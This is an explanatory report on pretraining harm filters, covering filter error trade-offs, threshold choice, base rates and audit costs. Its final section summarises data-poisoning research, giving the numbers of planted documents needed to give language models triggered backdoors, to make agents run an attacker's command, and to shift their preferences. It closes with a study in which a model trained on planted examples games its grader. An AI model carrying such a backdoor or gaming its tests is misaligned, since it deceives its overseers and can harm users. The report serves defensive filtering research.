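# False negatives and false positives in pretraining harm filters: what each error costs and where to set the threshold

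## What does a harm filter do, and what two errors can it make?

A harm filter scores each document in a language model's pretraining data for harmfulness and usually removes those that score above a threshold. Developers filter the data because dangerous knowledge and bad habits are hard to remove from a model once it has learned them. Every filter keeps some harmful documents (false negatives) and removes some harmless ones (false positives). With a given scorer, a developer can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

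Harm filters of the kind discussed here work on the first two stages of a language model's training, pretraining and midtraining. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model goes through hundreds of billions or more tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Most of its knowledge comes from this stage. Midtraining, which some developers call annealing, is shorter and uses a smaller, better dataset with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. These two stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a reliable assistant. Post-training makes it one, using example conversations and pairs of answers marked to show which is better. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion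 in midtraining and about 4 billion in the conversation part of post-training.

### One document on its way through

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to minimize what a model learned about the biology relevant to bioweapons. A program first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. Documents with two or more matches went to a classifier, a small model they had trained to tell worrying biology from other text. The classifier scored each document in chunks, and the filter removed the document if any chunk scored above the threshold of 0.0105. It removed Wikipedia's article on a 2020 college basketball tournament from the midtraining data. The article is about seedings and byes, but it also mentions that the COVID-19 pandemic ended the tournament after one day, which presumably triggered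 the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues then replaced the removed documents with other text, so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, and Tice and colleagues did the same. Wrongly removing a document therefore need not shorten training, but the model misses whatever that document would have taught it that the replacement does not.

Developers usually remove flagged documents, but they can also rewrite or annotate them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote unsafe web pages into safer ones and marked unsafe content with a special token. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept flagged documents in the corpus and inserted a short comment into each, in the voice of an assistant with good values. How much damage an error does depends on which action is used. Adding an unneeded comment to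 a harmless page does very little damage, so Minder and colleagues chose a threshold that errs toward flagging.

### The four outcomes

A document is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either keeps it or removes it. Two of the four combinations are errors.

| | Filter keeps it | Filter removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful document** | Missed document (false negative) | Correct removal (true positive) |
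| **Harmless document** | Correct keep (true negative) | Wrongly removed document (false positive) |

Suppose a corpus holds one million documents, of which 10,000 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the harmful share before filtering, is 1%. A filter removes 9,500 of the harmful documents and 49,500 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful documents it removes, is 95%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless documents it removes, is 49,500 out of 990,000, or 5%. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are harmful, is 9,500 out of 59,000, or about 16%.

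A filter that catches 95% of the bad and spares 95% of the good can thus still be wrong about five removals in six. The base rate is the reason. With base rate *b*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

If the base rate of harmful documents is 9% instead of 1%, the same filter's precision rises from 16% to 65%. Precision measured on a test set with many harmful documents is therefore a poor guide to precision on a web corpus, where such documents may be rare.

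### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold removes more harmful and more harmless documents, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. Their values at a given threshold are the filter's operating point. With the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical, a scorer's operating points form a curve from the bottom left corner, where the filter removes nothing, to the top right, where it removes everything. A scorer that guessed at random would give a straight diagonal line between those corners. The better the scorer, the closer its curve bends toward the top left.

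*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports enough about one scorer to place three points on such a curve. The paper uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so "harmful" here means medical. The table gives the paper's recall and precision figures, except for the 72% precision in the middle row, which is calculated from the recall and F1 score (explained below) reported for that threshold.

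| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Missed, per 100 medical documents | Wrongly removed, per 100 medical documents | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 51% | 94% | 49 | 3 | about 0.3% |
| Middle | 85% | 72% | 15 | 33 | about 3% |
| Low | 99% | 45% | 1 | 121 | about 12% |

The last three columns are arithmetic too. The false positive rates need a base rate, and the figures imply one of about 9%: the low threshold removed 20% of the corpus by tokens, 45% of the removed documents were medical, and those were nearly all the medical documents there were. (This assumes that medical documents are about as long as others. The high threshold, which selects 5% of tokens, gives the same 9%.)

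As the threshold drops, the filter wrongly removes many more harmless documents for each extra medical document it catches. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 34 more medical documents and wrongly removes 30 more harmless ones, slightly less than one for each catch. Catching the next 14 removes another 88 harmless documents, more than six for each. This happens even with a good scorer, which gives a random medical document a higher score than a random non-medical one 98% of the time.

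Glarou and Jaggi used the same scorer with two different thresholds because its errors had different consequences in each use. For removal they set a low threshold, since they wanted hardly any medical text to survive. They also trained their model *against* a set of medical documents. They used a high threshold to choose that set, because a harmless document in it would have damaged knowledge they meant to keep.

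The middle threshold gives the highest F1 score, a common measure of a classifier that combines precision and recall. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used the F1 threshold by default in their experiments on medicine, as a fair balance between precision and recall. F1 is twice the number of correct removals, divided by the sum of that same figure, the number of harmful documents missed and the number of harmless ones removed. The two errors have equal weight in this formula, so anyone who sets a filter by F1 is in effect assuming that they are equally bad.

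Filters are comparable by their operating points but not by their raw thresholds, because what a threshold means depends on how the scorer spreads its scores. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives its main results at a threshold of 0.939. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105, and Minder and colleagues counted as harmful anything that scored 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 5.

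Changing a filter's threshold reduces one error by increasing the other. Reducing one without increasing the other takes a better scorer or a smaller unit of removal. A long, otherwise ordinary page may contain two sentences of unwanted content, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or remove the entire page. Rathi and Radford instead scored individual tokens and hid only the medical ones from training. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their models kept more knowledge of related biology than models trained with whole documents removed.

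### What does the scoring

The harm scorer that needs the least compute is a word list. Tice and colleagues, who wanted to remove text about AI systems behaving badly, wrote one by hand. Some entries, such as "Skynet" or "RLHF" (a post-training method), were enough on their own to flag a document. Others flagged a document only when a word for an intelligent machine appeared together with a word such as "kills" or "deceives". Word lists can reach very high recall. The list that O'Brien and colleagues built caught 98% of the target documents in their tests, at a precision between 44% and 58%. But matching words does not show how a text uses them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention, which can trip a filter by containing the term "self-harm".

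Small trained classifiers do better on this. They learn from labeled examples and need little enough computing power to run over a large corpus. People cannot read enough pages to label them all, so developers increasingly get the labels from a large language model. Mendu and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 Omni, a large model from OpenAI, and checked its labels on 491 web pages that two experts had also labeled. It caught 79% of the toxic pages at a precision of 87%. They then used its labels to train a far smaller classifier, HarmFormer, which reached a recall of 81% and a precision of 88%. These slightly higher scores don't show that HarmFormer is more accurate than GPT-4 Omni, because HarmFormer's test labels also came from GPT-4 Omni, and any mistake it had copied from the larger model counted as correct.

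Cost is the main reason not to have the large model score the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the best of the scorers they compared but too expensive to run on everything.

The two-stage filter of O'Brien and colleagues first checked every document against a word list. More than nine in ten pretraining documents had too few hits to need further review. Only the rest would go to a classifier, which was meant to clear the harmless ones. Because the classifier never receives the documents that the word list lets through, the recall of the whole filter cannot exceed the recall of the list. If the list catches 98% of harmful documents and the classifier confirms 90% of those, the filter catches 88%. The word list therefore has to flag documents liberally, and the classifier then improves precision but loses some recall.

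Adding a better scorer as a second stage does not guarantee a better filter either. Chen and colleagues trained models on data filtered by their small classifier alone, and on data filtered by the classifier followed by the instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifier alone reduced knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The two-stage filter did not, and the model's score on questions about these weapons rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was their test documents, which language models had written and which probably did not resemble real web pages closely enough. A scorer that does better than others on such a test set may not do better on the corpus.

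### Harmful in what sense?

So far "harmful" has meant whatever the developer wants to remove from the corpus. In practice, there are two different targets. The first is hazardous knowledge, or information that helps someone cause serious harm, such as a methods paper on rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The second is a disposition, or a tendency in how the model behaves, such as deceiving people or seeking power. A relevant document might be a short story in which a ship's computer lies to the crew to avoid being switched off. A scorer built to detect hazardous knowledge won't necessarily flag this story, because it contains no dangerous facts, and a scorer built for dispositions could likewise miss the methods paper. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the two targets also respond differently to filtering, because precise facts come from a small number of documents and general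 tendencies do not.

Many documents are hard to classify as harmful or harmless. A safety data sheet for an industrial chemical lists how poisonous it is, what it reacts with and how to treat someone who has inhaled it. Minder and colleagues found such sheets among the typical false alarms in their scorer's most severe class. The sheets are harder to judge for a filter aimed at hazardous knowledge, because a few of those facts could help a poisoner, though they help far more factory workers and nurses. A survivor's account of abuse may describe violence in more detail than a page that celebrates it, and a scorer that relies on the description will rate the account as worse. Mendu and colleagues added a middle label, "Topical", for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it, and they recommend keeping those pages. The survivor's account would presumably get that label. The distinction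 is hard to automate, however, and most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that reported a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it.

All these judgments concern what a page would do to a reader, or what a reader could do with it. But a pretraining filter is meant to change what a model does after training, and a document that is harmless to readers can be harmful to train on. The list that Tice and colleagues wrote removed essays by AI safety researchers, science fiction, and a news report on a public meeting about military ethics. No content moderator would object to any of these, yet the model trained without such text chose deceptive or power-seeking actions less often in test scenarios. Conversely, some toxic pages may be useful to train on. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text sometimes resisted manipulation less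 well than models trained on it.

The label "harmful" in the table of outcomes can therefore mislead. A filter that catches every page that is harmful to read could still miss most of what is harmful to train on, and some of its correct removals could make the model worse. The choice of threshold should depend on how missed documents and wrongly removed ones affect the finished model, as well as on how many of each there are.

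## How many documents does a filter miss or wrongly remove?

The number of errors depends on the size of the corpus and its base rate, as well as on the filter's recall and false positive rate. For a corpus of *N* documents with base rate *b*, a filter with recall *R* and false positive rate *F* produces

missed documents = *Nb*(1 − *R*)

wrongly removed documents = *N*(1 − *b*)*F*

Both counts grow in proportion to the size of the corpus, while precision, by the formula given earlier, does not depend on it.

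A hypothetical corpus has 500 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 500,000, are harmful. A filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% catches 475,000 of them and misses 25,000. It also removes about 10 million harmless documents. Its precision is about 4.5%, so about 21 of every 22 documents it removes are harmless.

Half a billion documents is a realistic size for a research experiment. Minder and colleagues used a corpus of about that many, and O'Brien and colleagues used a pretraining corpus of 410 million, each containing around 500 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a pretraining mix twelve times as large, at 6 trillion tokens. If its documents were the same length and the filter had the same error rates, the filter would miss 300,000 documents and wrongly remove 120 million.

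The next table keeps the corpus at 500 million documents and the filter as it was, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Harmful documents | Missed | Wrongly removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 10.0 million | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 25,000 | 10.0 million | 4.5% |
| 1% | 5 million | 250,000 | 9.9 million | 32% |
| 3% | 15 million | 750,000 | 9.7 million | 59% |

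Misses rise in proportion to the base rate, while the number of wrongly removed documents hardly changes. Which row applies depends on what the developer wants to keep out. According to labels from Mendu and colleagues, toxic pages make up 4.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb, two cleaned-up corpora made from it. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous are presumably far rarer. When the target is rare, almost everything the filter removes is harmless. Precision is reasonable for a common target, but the filter misses hundreds of thousands of documents.

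Modest improvements to the filter do not change these results much. For half of the removed documents to be harmful at a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%. Experimenters have planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents. To miss fewer than that, the filter would need a recall above 99.95%, which means letting through fewer than one harmful document in 2,000. The highest recalls among the filters described so far are 98% and 99%.

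### From documents to tokens

Developers plan training in tokens, so the effect of an error also depends on the document's length. At 1,000 tokens per document, the 10 million wrongly removed documents in the example contain 10 billion tokens, or 2% of the training budget. The 25,000 missed documents contain 25 million tokens, or 0.005%.

Errors probably don't fall evenly on long and short documents. O'Brien and colleagues and Maini and colleagues both scored long documents in chunks and gave each document the score of its highest-scoring chunk, so every extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each chunk of harmless text independently has a 0.5% chance of scoring above the threshold. The filter then removes 0.5% of harmless one-chunk pages but 9.5% of harmless twenty-chunk reports. Word lists have the same bias if they count matches anywhere in the text. The share of tokens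 lost will therefore tend to be larger than the share of documents lost.

Reading only the start of a document can cause false negatives. HarmFormer, the classifier that Mendu and colleagues trained, takes in at most 1,024 tokens, so it can't detect harmful text later in a page unless a developer splits the page into shorter pieces.

Developers have handled the gap that filtering leaves in the token budget in different ways. Tice and colleagues filled it with random samples from the documents they had kept. In pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data. In midtraining, at least for the two-stage filter, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the amount of scientific text stayed about the same. Minder and colleagues trained one filtered model for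 comparison. They left the flagged documents in its data but excluded them from the training loss, so it learned from 5.5% fewer tokens than the unfiltered model.

Refilling the token budget from the retained corpus repeats some of the documents the filter missed. If a filter removes a share *r* of the tokens, the developer has to repeat a share *r*/(1 − *r*) of what is left. The word list of Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, so about a tenth of the retained documents would appear twice, including about a tenth of any misses. In the 500-million-document example, the filter removes 2.1%, so about 530 of the 25,000 missed documents would appear twice.

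Some developers also repeat documents on purpose. *Olmo 3* sorts web pages by topic and then by a quality score, and repeats the best ones. Its example discards the bottom 40% of pages and uses the top 5% seven times, the maximum it allows. The quality score is higher for text that resembles chatbot answers and plain-language explanations, so a clear explanation of something dangerous could score high enough that the model would train on it seven times if the harm filter missed it.

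Minder and colleagues drew their corpus from this mix and kept its repeats. They scored each unique document once within a data file and copied the result to its duplicates, so one scoring error, whether a miss or a false alarm, could count up to seven times. For a corpus like this, the number of times the model trains on missed documents is a better measure than the number of missed documents.

Quality filters don't reliably catch what a harm filter misses. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality filter trained with Wikipedia as its example of good text. The filter removed 15% of all sentences but only 6.5% of those that harm detectors had flagged, which is less than random removal would have caught.

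### An audit of one scorer's flags

The clearest published evidence on precision in a real pretraining corpus comes from Minder and colleagues, who checked the scorer they had used, a small classifier released by Maini and colleagues that rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). It gave 77.4% of the unique documents a 0, while 4.7% scored at or above the threshold of 3 (2.7% scored 3, 1.0% scored 4 and 1.0% scored 5).

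Minder and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger language model, score samples of the flagged documents again. Of 975 documents in the most severe class, Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign, meaning 0 or 1. The typical false alarms were

- WHOIS lookups (records of who registered a web address)
- pages full of piracy keywords
- spam written to attract search engines
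- safety data sheets
- source code.

The milder classes did little better. Claude lowered the score of 85% of the documents rated 3 and 98% of those rated 4.

These figures also put the precision of the whole filter between about 10% and 38%, so roughly six to nine in ten flagged documents were false alarms. Of the documents rated 3, 15% were harmful in Claude's judgment, and the rest dropped to a lower score and count as false alarms. The share is uncertain for documents rated 4 or 5, because they could lose points and still score 3 or above. If hardly any did, the filter's precision is about 10%. It is 38% if every document rated 4 stayed at 3 or above, along with every document rated 5 that Claude did not call benign.

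The same type of scorer did much better on its developers' own test. Maini and colleagues published a table comparing its scores with GPT-4o-mini's labels, which they treated as correct, for about 3,000 web pages. At a threshold of 3, the table gives a precision of 75% and a false positive rate of 1%, while the audit implies a false positive rate of about 3% to 4%. One likely reason for the gap is that the test used fairly clean web pages, with few domain records or code files for the scorer to misjudge. Claude may also be a more lenient judge than GPT-4o-mini. The audit had no human labels to show which model was right.

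The audit did not measure how many harmful documents the filter misses, because it covered only documents that had scored at least 3. Among those, the scorer rarely rated a document too low. Claude raised only 3 of 1,000 documents rated 3 or 4 to the severe class. Any missed documents would be in the other 95.3% of the corpus, which nobody checked. The grid suggests there could be many, since it puts the scorer's recall at 56%, which means missing 44% of harmful documents.

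### Other published figures

No published audit measures both recall and precision on a human-labeled random sample of a pretraining corpus. The available figures come from test sets, each with its own peculiarities.

| Scorer | Test documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (O'Brien and colleagues) | Biology papers, rewrites of them, and other texts including web pages | 98% | 44% |
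| HarmFormer (Mendu and colleagues) | Web pages with most of the safe ones taken out, labeled by GPT-4 Omni | 81% | 88% |
| Single classifier (Maini and colleagues) | Web pages labeled by GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 75% |
| Two scorers combined (Maini and colleagues) | The same web pages | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published grids at a threshold of 3. The combined scorer takes the higher of the scores from a small classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters. It catches far more harmful pages than the single classifier, but its false positive rate is almost 8% instead of 1%. In a summary table, Maini and colleagues report different recall figures for the same scorers and threshold, 66% for the single classifier and 75% for the combination. The two sets of figures differ enough that even a scorer's own developers may not know its recall to within ten percentage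 points.

Older tools did much worse on this test. Llama Guard, a model built to moderate chatbot conversations, caught 26% of the pages rated 3 or higher. A profanity checker, the kind of tool developers have used on pretraining data, caught 9%.

An overall recall figure can also obscure differences between types of harm. HarmFormer catches 88% of toxic sexual pages but only 44% of pages that promote hate or violence. A developer who used it mainly to filter out violent extremism would miss more than half of the target pages.

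Even the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on the base rate, changes with the kind of harmless documents in the test. O'Brien and colleagues' figures imply that their word list flagged about 69% of the harmless test documents. It flagged only 8.4% of all documents in the pretraining corpus, so its false positive rate there was at most 8.4%. The rates differ because many of the harmless test documents were biology papers, which share vocabulary with the documents the filter is meant to remove, while most web pages have nothing to do with biology.

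The list's precision was probably higher in the test than on the pretraining corpus, although the list looked worse in the test by the other measure. In the test, 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. In pretraining, the classifier confirmed only about one in nine of the list's flags at a threshold of 0.5.

### Why misses are hard to count

An auditor can estimate a filter's precision by reading a few hundred of the documents it removed. Recall is harder to estimate, because the auditor has to find harmful documents among those the filter kept. The two can differ widely. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that 83.7% of the posts flagged by Bluesky's moderation service were harmful. The researchers also labeled 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network, and the service had flagged only 22.2% of the harmful posts in that sample. The study covers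 social network posts, not pretraining data, but the same method can be used on both.

A sample of 1,000 was enough there because harmful posts were fairly common and the service missed most of them. In the 500-million-document example, the filter keeps about 490 million documents, of which 25,000 are harmful, or one in 19,600. A random sample of 1,000 kept documents would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time, so an auditor who found none would learn very little about how many the filter had missed.

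A filter may have missed many harmful documents even if a random sample of the documents it kept contains none. If a share *p* of the kept documents is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest *p* consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean documents, up to 0.3% of the kept documents could still be harmful, or almost 1.5 million in the example.

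To certify fewer than 250 misses, the auditor has to bring 3/*n* below 250 in 490 million. That takes about 5.9 million labels, all of them "harmless". At one minute per document, labeling them would take one person about 49 working years. Even if the filter had missed only 100 documents, the sample would contain at least one of them about 70% of the time, and the auditor would then need an even larger sample.

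Auditors can find misses faster by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where a good scorer's misses should cluster. But to promise fewer than 250 misses, they must also account for the hundreds of millions of documents with very low scores, and the same calculation applies to those.

An auditor who starts from documents already known to be harmful needs only a thousandth as many labels. If a filter catches all of about 6,000 such documents, its recall is above 99.95% with the same confidence. This holds only if the 6,000 are a fair sample of the harmful documents in the corpus, including those that are hard to recognize. In practice, people find harmful documents by searching for them, often with tools much like the filter, so the sample may leave out documents the filter would miss.

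The existing tests have this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues took the labeled web pages for their filter's training and test data from pages that their word list had already flagged. Harmful web pages that the list missed could not enter the test this way, so the 98% recall mostly describes scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Mendu and colleagues drew most of their human-labeled pages from a pool that GPT-4 Omni had selected from a million web pages, using deliberately broad instructions. With those instructions, GPT-4 Omni had caught all of about 200 test pages, but these were most likely easy ones because they came from searches on the harmful topics. By the same 3/*n* rule, a perfect result on 200 pages is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.5%.

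Language models could label millions of documents. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4 Omni label 3 million pages. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, an audit of 5.9 million documents would produce about 5,900 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. The true rate might be much higher. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) gave language models one sentence at a time and found that they caught most of the harmful ones, with recall often above 85%, but their precision was often below 30%.

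The labeling model's own misses are more serious, because nobody reviews the documents it labels harmless. An auditor can correct for GPT-4 Omni's 79% recall by enlarging the sample from 5.9 million to about 7.4 million, but only if its misses are unrelated to the filter's. That is doubtful for HarmFormer, which was trained on GPT-4 Omni's labels and probably misses some of the same harmful pages. The count would leave out any harmful page that both models label harmless.

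## Can a few hundred missed documents change how a model behaves?

The filter in the 500-million-document example misses 25,000 documents, which make up 0.005% of the training tokens. Research on data poisoning, in which experimenters deliberately plant documents in a training corpus, shows that far less text can change how a model behaves. A few hundred planted documents can give a model a backdoor, a behavior that it shows only when a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in its input. It is much less clear whether a few hundred documents that a filter missed by accident could do the same.

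### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to test whether the outcome depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the corpus. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus and ran every combination three times.

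The planted documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

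The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. If the outcome had depended on the documents' share of the training data, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 of them to match the smallest. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after seeing about the same number of planted documents.

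Gibberish is a crude behavior, so Souly and colleagues also tested a switch from English to German after the trigger. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the middle of its pretraining and continued training it on clean text mixed with planted text, varying the planted share from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the rate at which the model switched to German depended on how many planted samples it had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the mixture.

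However, the model needed more planted samples when many of them fell into the same training step, perhaps because it has to update several times in a row to learn the pattern. When steps contained nothing but planted text, it needed about four steps of 1,024 samples each, or some 4,000 samples. The required number was about the same whether the model was a quarter of the way through pretraining or almost finished, so the amount of clean text it had already seen made little difference.

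Ordinary tests would not have exposed the German backdoor. On eight standard benchmarks, a backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

The backdoor faded slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone. Over at least 1,700 more steps, the model switched to German less and less often. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the planted text, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule. They also imitated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English, which brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. A developer can copy that step only after working out which behavior to train against.

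By these results, the 25,000 misses in the example are a hundred times the number that was enough to change a model's behavior. A filter would need 99.98% recall to miss only 100 documents, the number that failed to change it.

### Where the dose matters

Other planted behaviors have needed much more text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on corpora with planted documents, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. They tested whether a trigger would make the agent run the attacker's chosen command. The table shows results for the largest model, which trained on 100 billion tokens. A prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 tries.

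| Planted share of tokens | Planted documents | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The bottom row corresponds to 0.07% of individual tries. Each row is a single run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the unexpected order of the last two rows to chance. In five other runs, across all three model sizes, they planted 250 documents and the attack never succeeded.

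These results don't show that the share of planted documents matters more than the count. With 50,000 planted documents, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, a pattern that neither the constant count nor the falling share predicts. The choice of trigger also made a large difference. In the largest model, at a share of 0.1%, the trigger in the table succeeded on an average of 10.5% of prompts over three runs, while a different trigger succeeded on 92.7%.

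Hu and colleagues also measured success after full post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured it in base models. Some of the gap between 250 documents and hundreds of thousands may therefore come from what post-training removed, and some from the harder task. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall to stop such attacks. Their own runs with few documents support this only weakly, since 250 documents had no effect and 2,500 had very little.

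Both of these teams used triggers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences that didn't need a trigger, such as a liking for Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each one gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the planted side than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so a little over half the time. In the largest base model, planted text raised that rate by 11.2 percentage points when it made up 0.001% of tokens, 18.7 points at 0.01% and 19.0 points at 0.1%.

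The shift grew with the share of planted tokens, but the number of planted tokens explains it better. All the models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a large model saw many more planted tokens than a small one at the same share. The table pairs runs with similar numbers of planted tokens but a tenfold difference in share. The token counts are calculated from the model sizes.

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift in the base model |
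|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | about 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

At an equal share of 0.001%, by contrast, the two models shifted by 3.0 and 11.1 points. The base model results are therefore consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of planted text matters more than how much clean text surrounds it, although a larger model may also learn more from each document, which this comparison cannot rule out. Unlike in their results, the preference shifted gradually rather than appearing suddenly at a particular number of documents.

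Most of the shift disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, and larger models kept less of it. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. A comparable amount of text shifted Graf and colleagues' two largest models by about 11 points, of which about 2 remained after fine-tuning.

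Size had the opposite effect on the agents. After post-training, the attack using the more effective trigger at a share of 0.1% succeeded on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. A trigger may protect a behavior from later training because clean conversations don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model out of the response. Any conversation could weaken a preference that has no trigger. Neither team tested this explanation.

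Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured general quality instead of a particular behavior. They planted two kinds of junk, gibberish and sudden switches to French, in the training data of models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Then they compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a model trained without the junk. (Perplexity here shows how badly a model predicts real text.) The relative increase Δ followed a power law in the planted share ε:

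Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

The exponent *a* determines how much the damage falls when a developer reduces the share. Cutting the share to a fifth cuts the damage to a fifth if *a* is 1, and to a twenty-fifth if *a* is 2. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the damage varied smoothly with the share around the best possible clean model. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. By their account, the exponent starts near 1, then falls toward 0 in smaller models and rises in larger ones.

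This law is a poor guide to the 0.005% of missed tokens in the example. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than the backdoor studies did, and warn that the law may not hold at very small shares. Also, most harmful web pages are ordinary prose, which should damage a model's ability to predict text less than gibberish does.

The best threshold still depends on how damage grows with the number of missed documents. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold and raises recall from 95% to 99%, which cuts the misses from 25,000 to 5,000. If damage grows gradually with the amount of missed text, this change reduces it. If 250 documents are enough for the full effect, the change doesn't help, because 5,000 is still twenty times that number. So if the number of documents needed is nearly constant, misses would be more dangerous, but most improvements in recall would not reduce that danger, and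 the developer would have to look for other defenses.

### When clean text strengthens the effect

In the experiments above, adding clean text either weakened the planted behavior or made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that in fine-tuning it sometimes strengthened the behavior. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 planted examples meant to make it answer in German when the user's name was Michael, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered 72% of Michael's prompts in German and still answered everyone else in English. Training for just as long on the planted examples alone produced no German, so the extra training time was not the cause.

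Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the planted examples, the trigger always appears together with a certain task, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with the behavior, and it mostly settles on the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger and without the behavior, which leaves only the trigger. The researchers express this in a simple regression model. With *P* planted and *K* clean examples, the fraction of the behavior that the model learns is

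*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*d* + *qK*))

where *q* is the similarity between the clean and planted tasks, from 0 to 1, and *c* and *d* are constants, with *d* much smaller than *c*. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set *c* to 1,500 and *d* to 50. Then 5,000 planted examples on their own give an *L* of 3%, and 100,000 closely matching clean ones raise it to 76%. However many clean examples there are, *L* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*P*), which for 250 planted examples is 14%. The formula therefore leaves a large role for the count, and so did the experiment. Among 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 planted ones before it learned to answer in German.

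The same thing happened with a worse behavior when Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 970 examples. The planted examples showed an assistant gaming the test it was graded on, under a special prompt that invited this. When all 970 were planted, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 were planted and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

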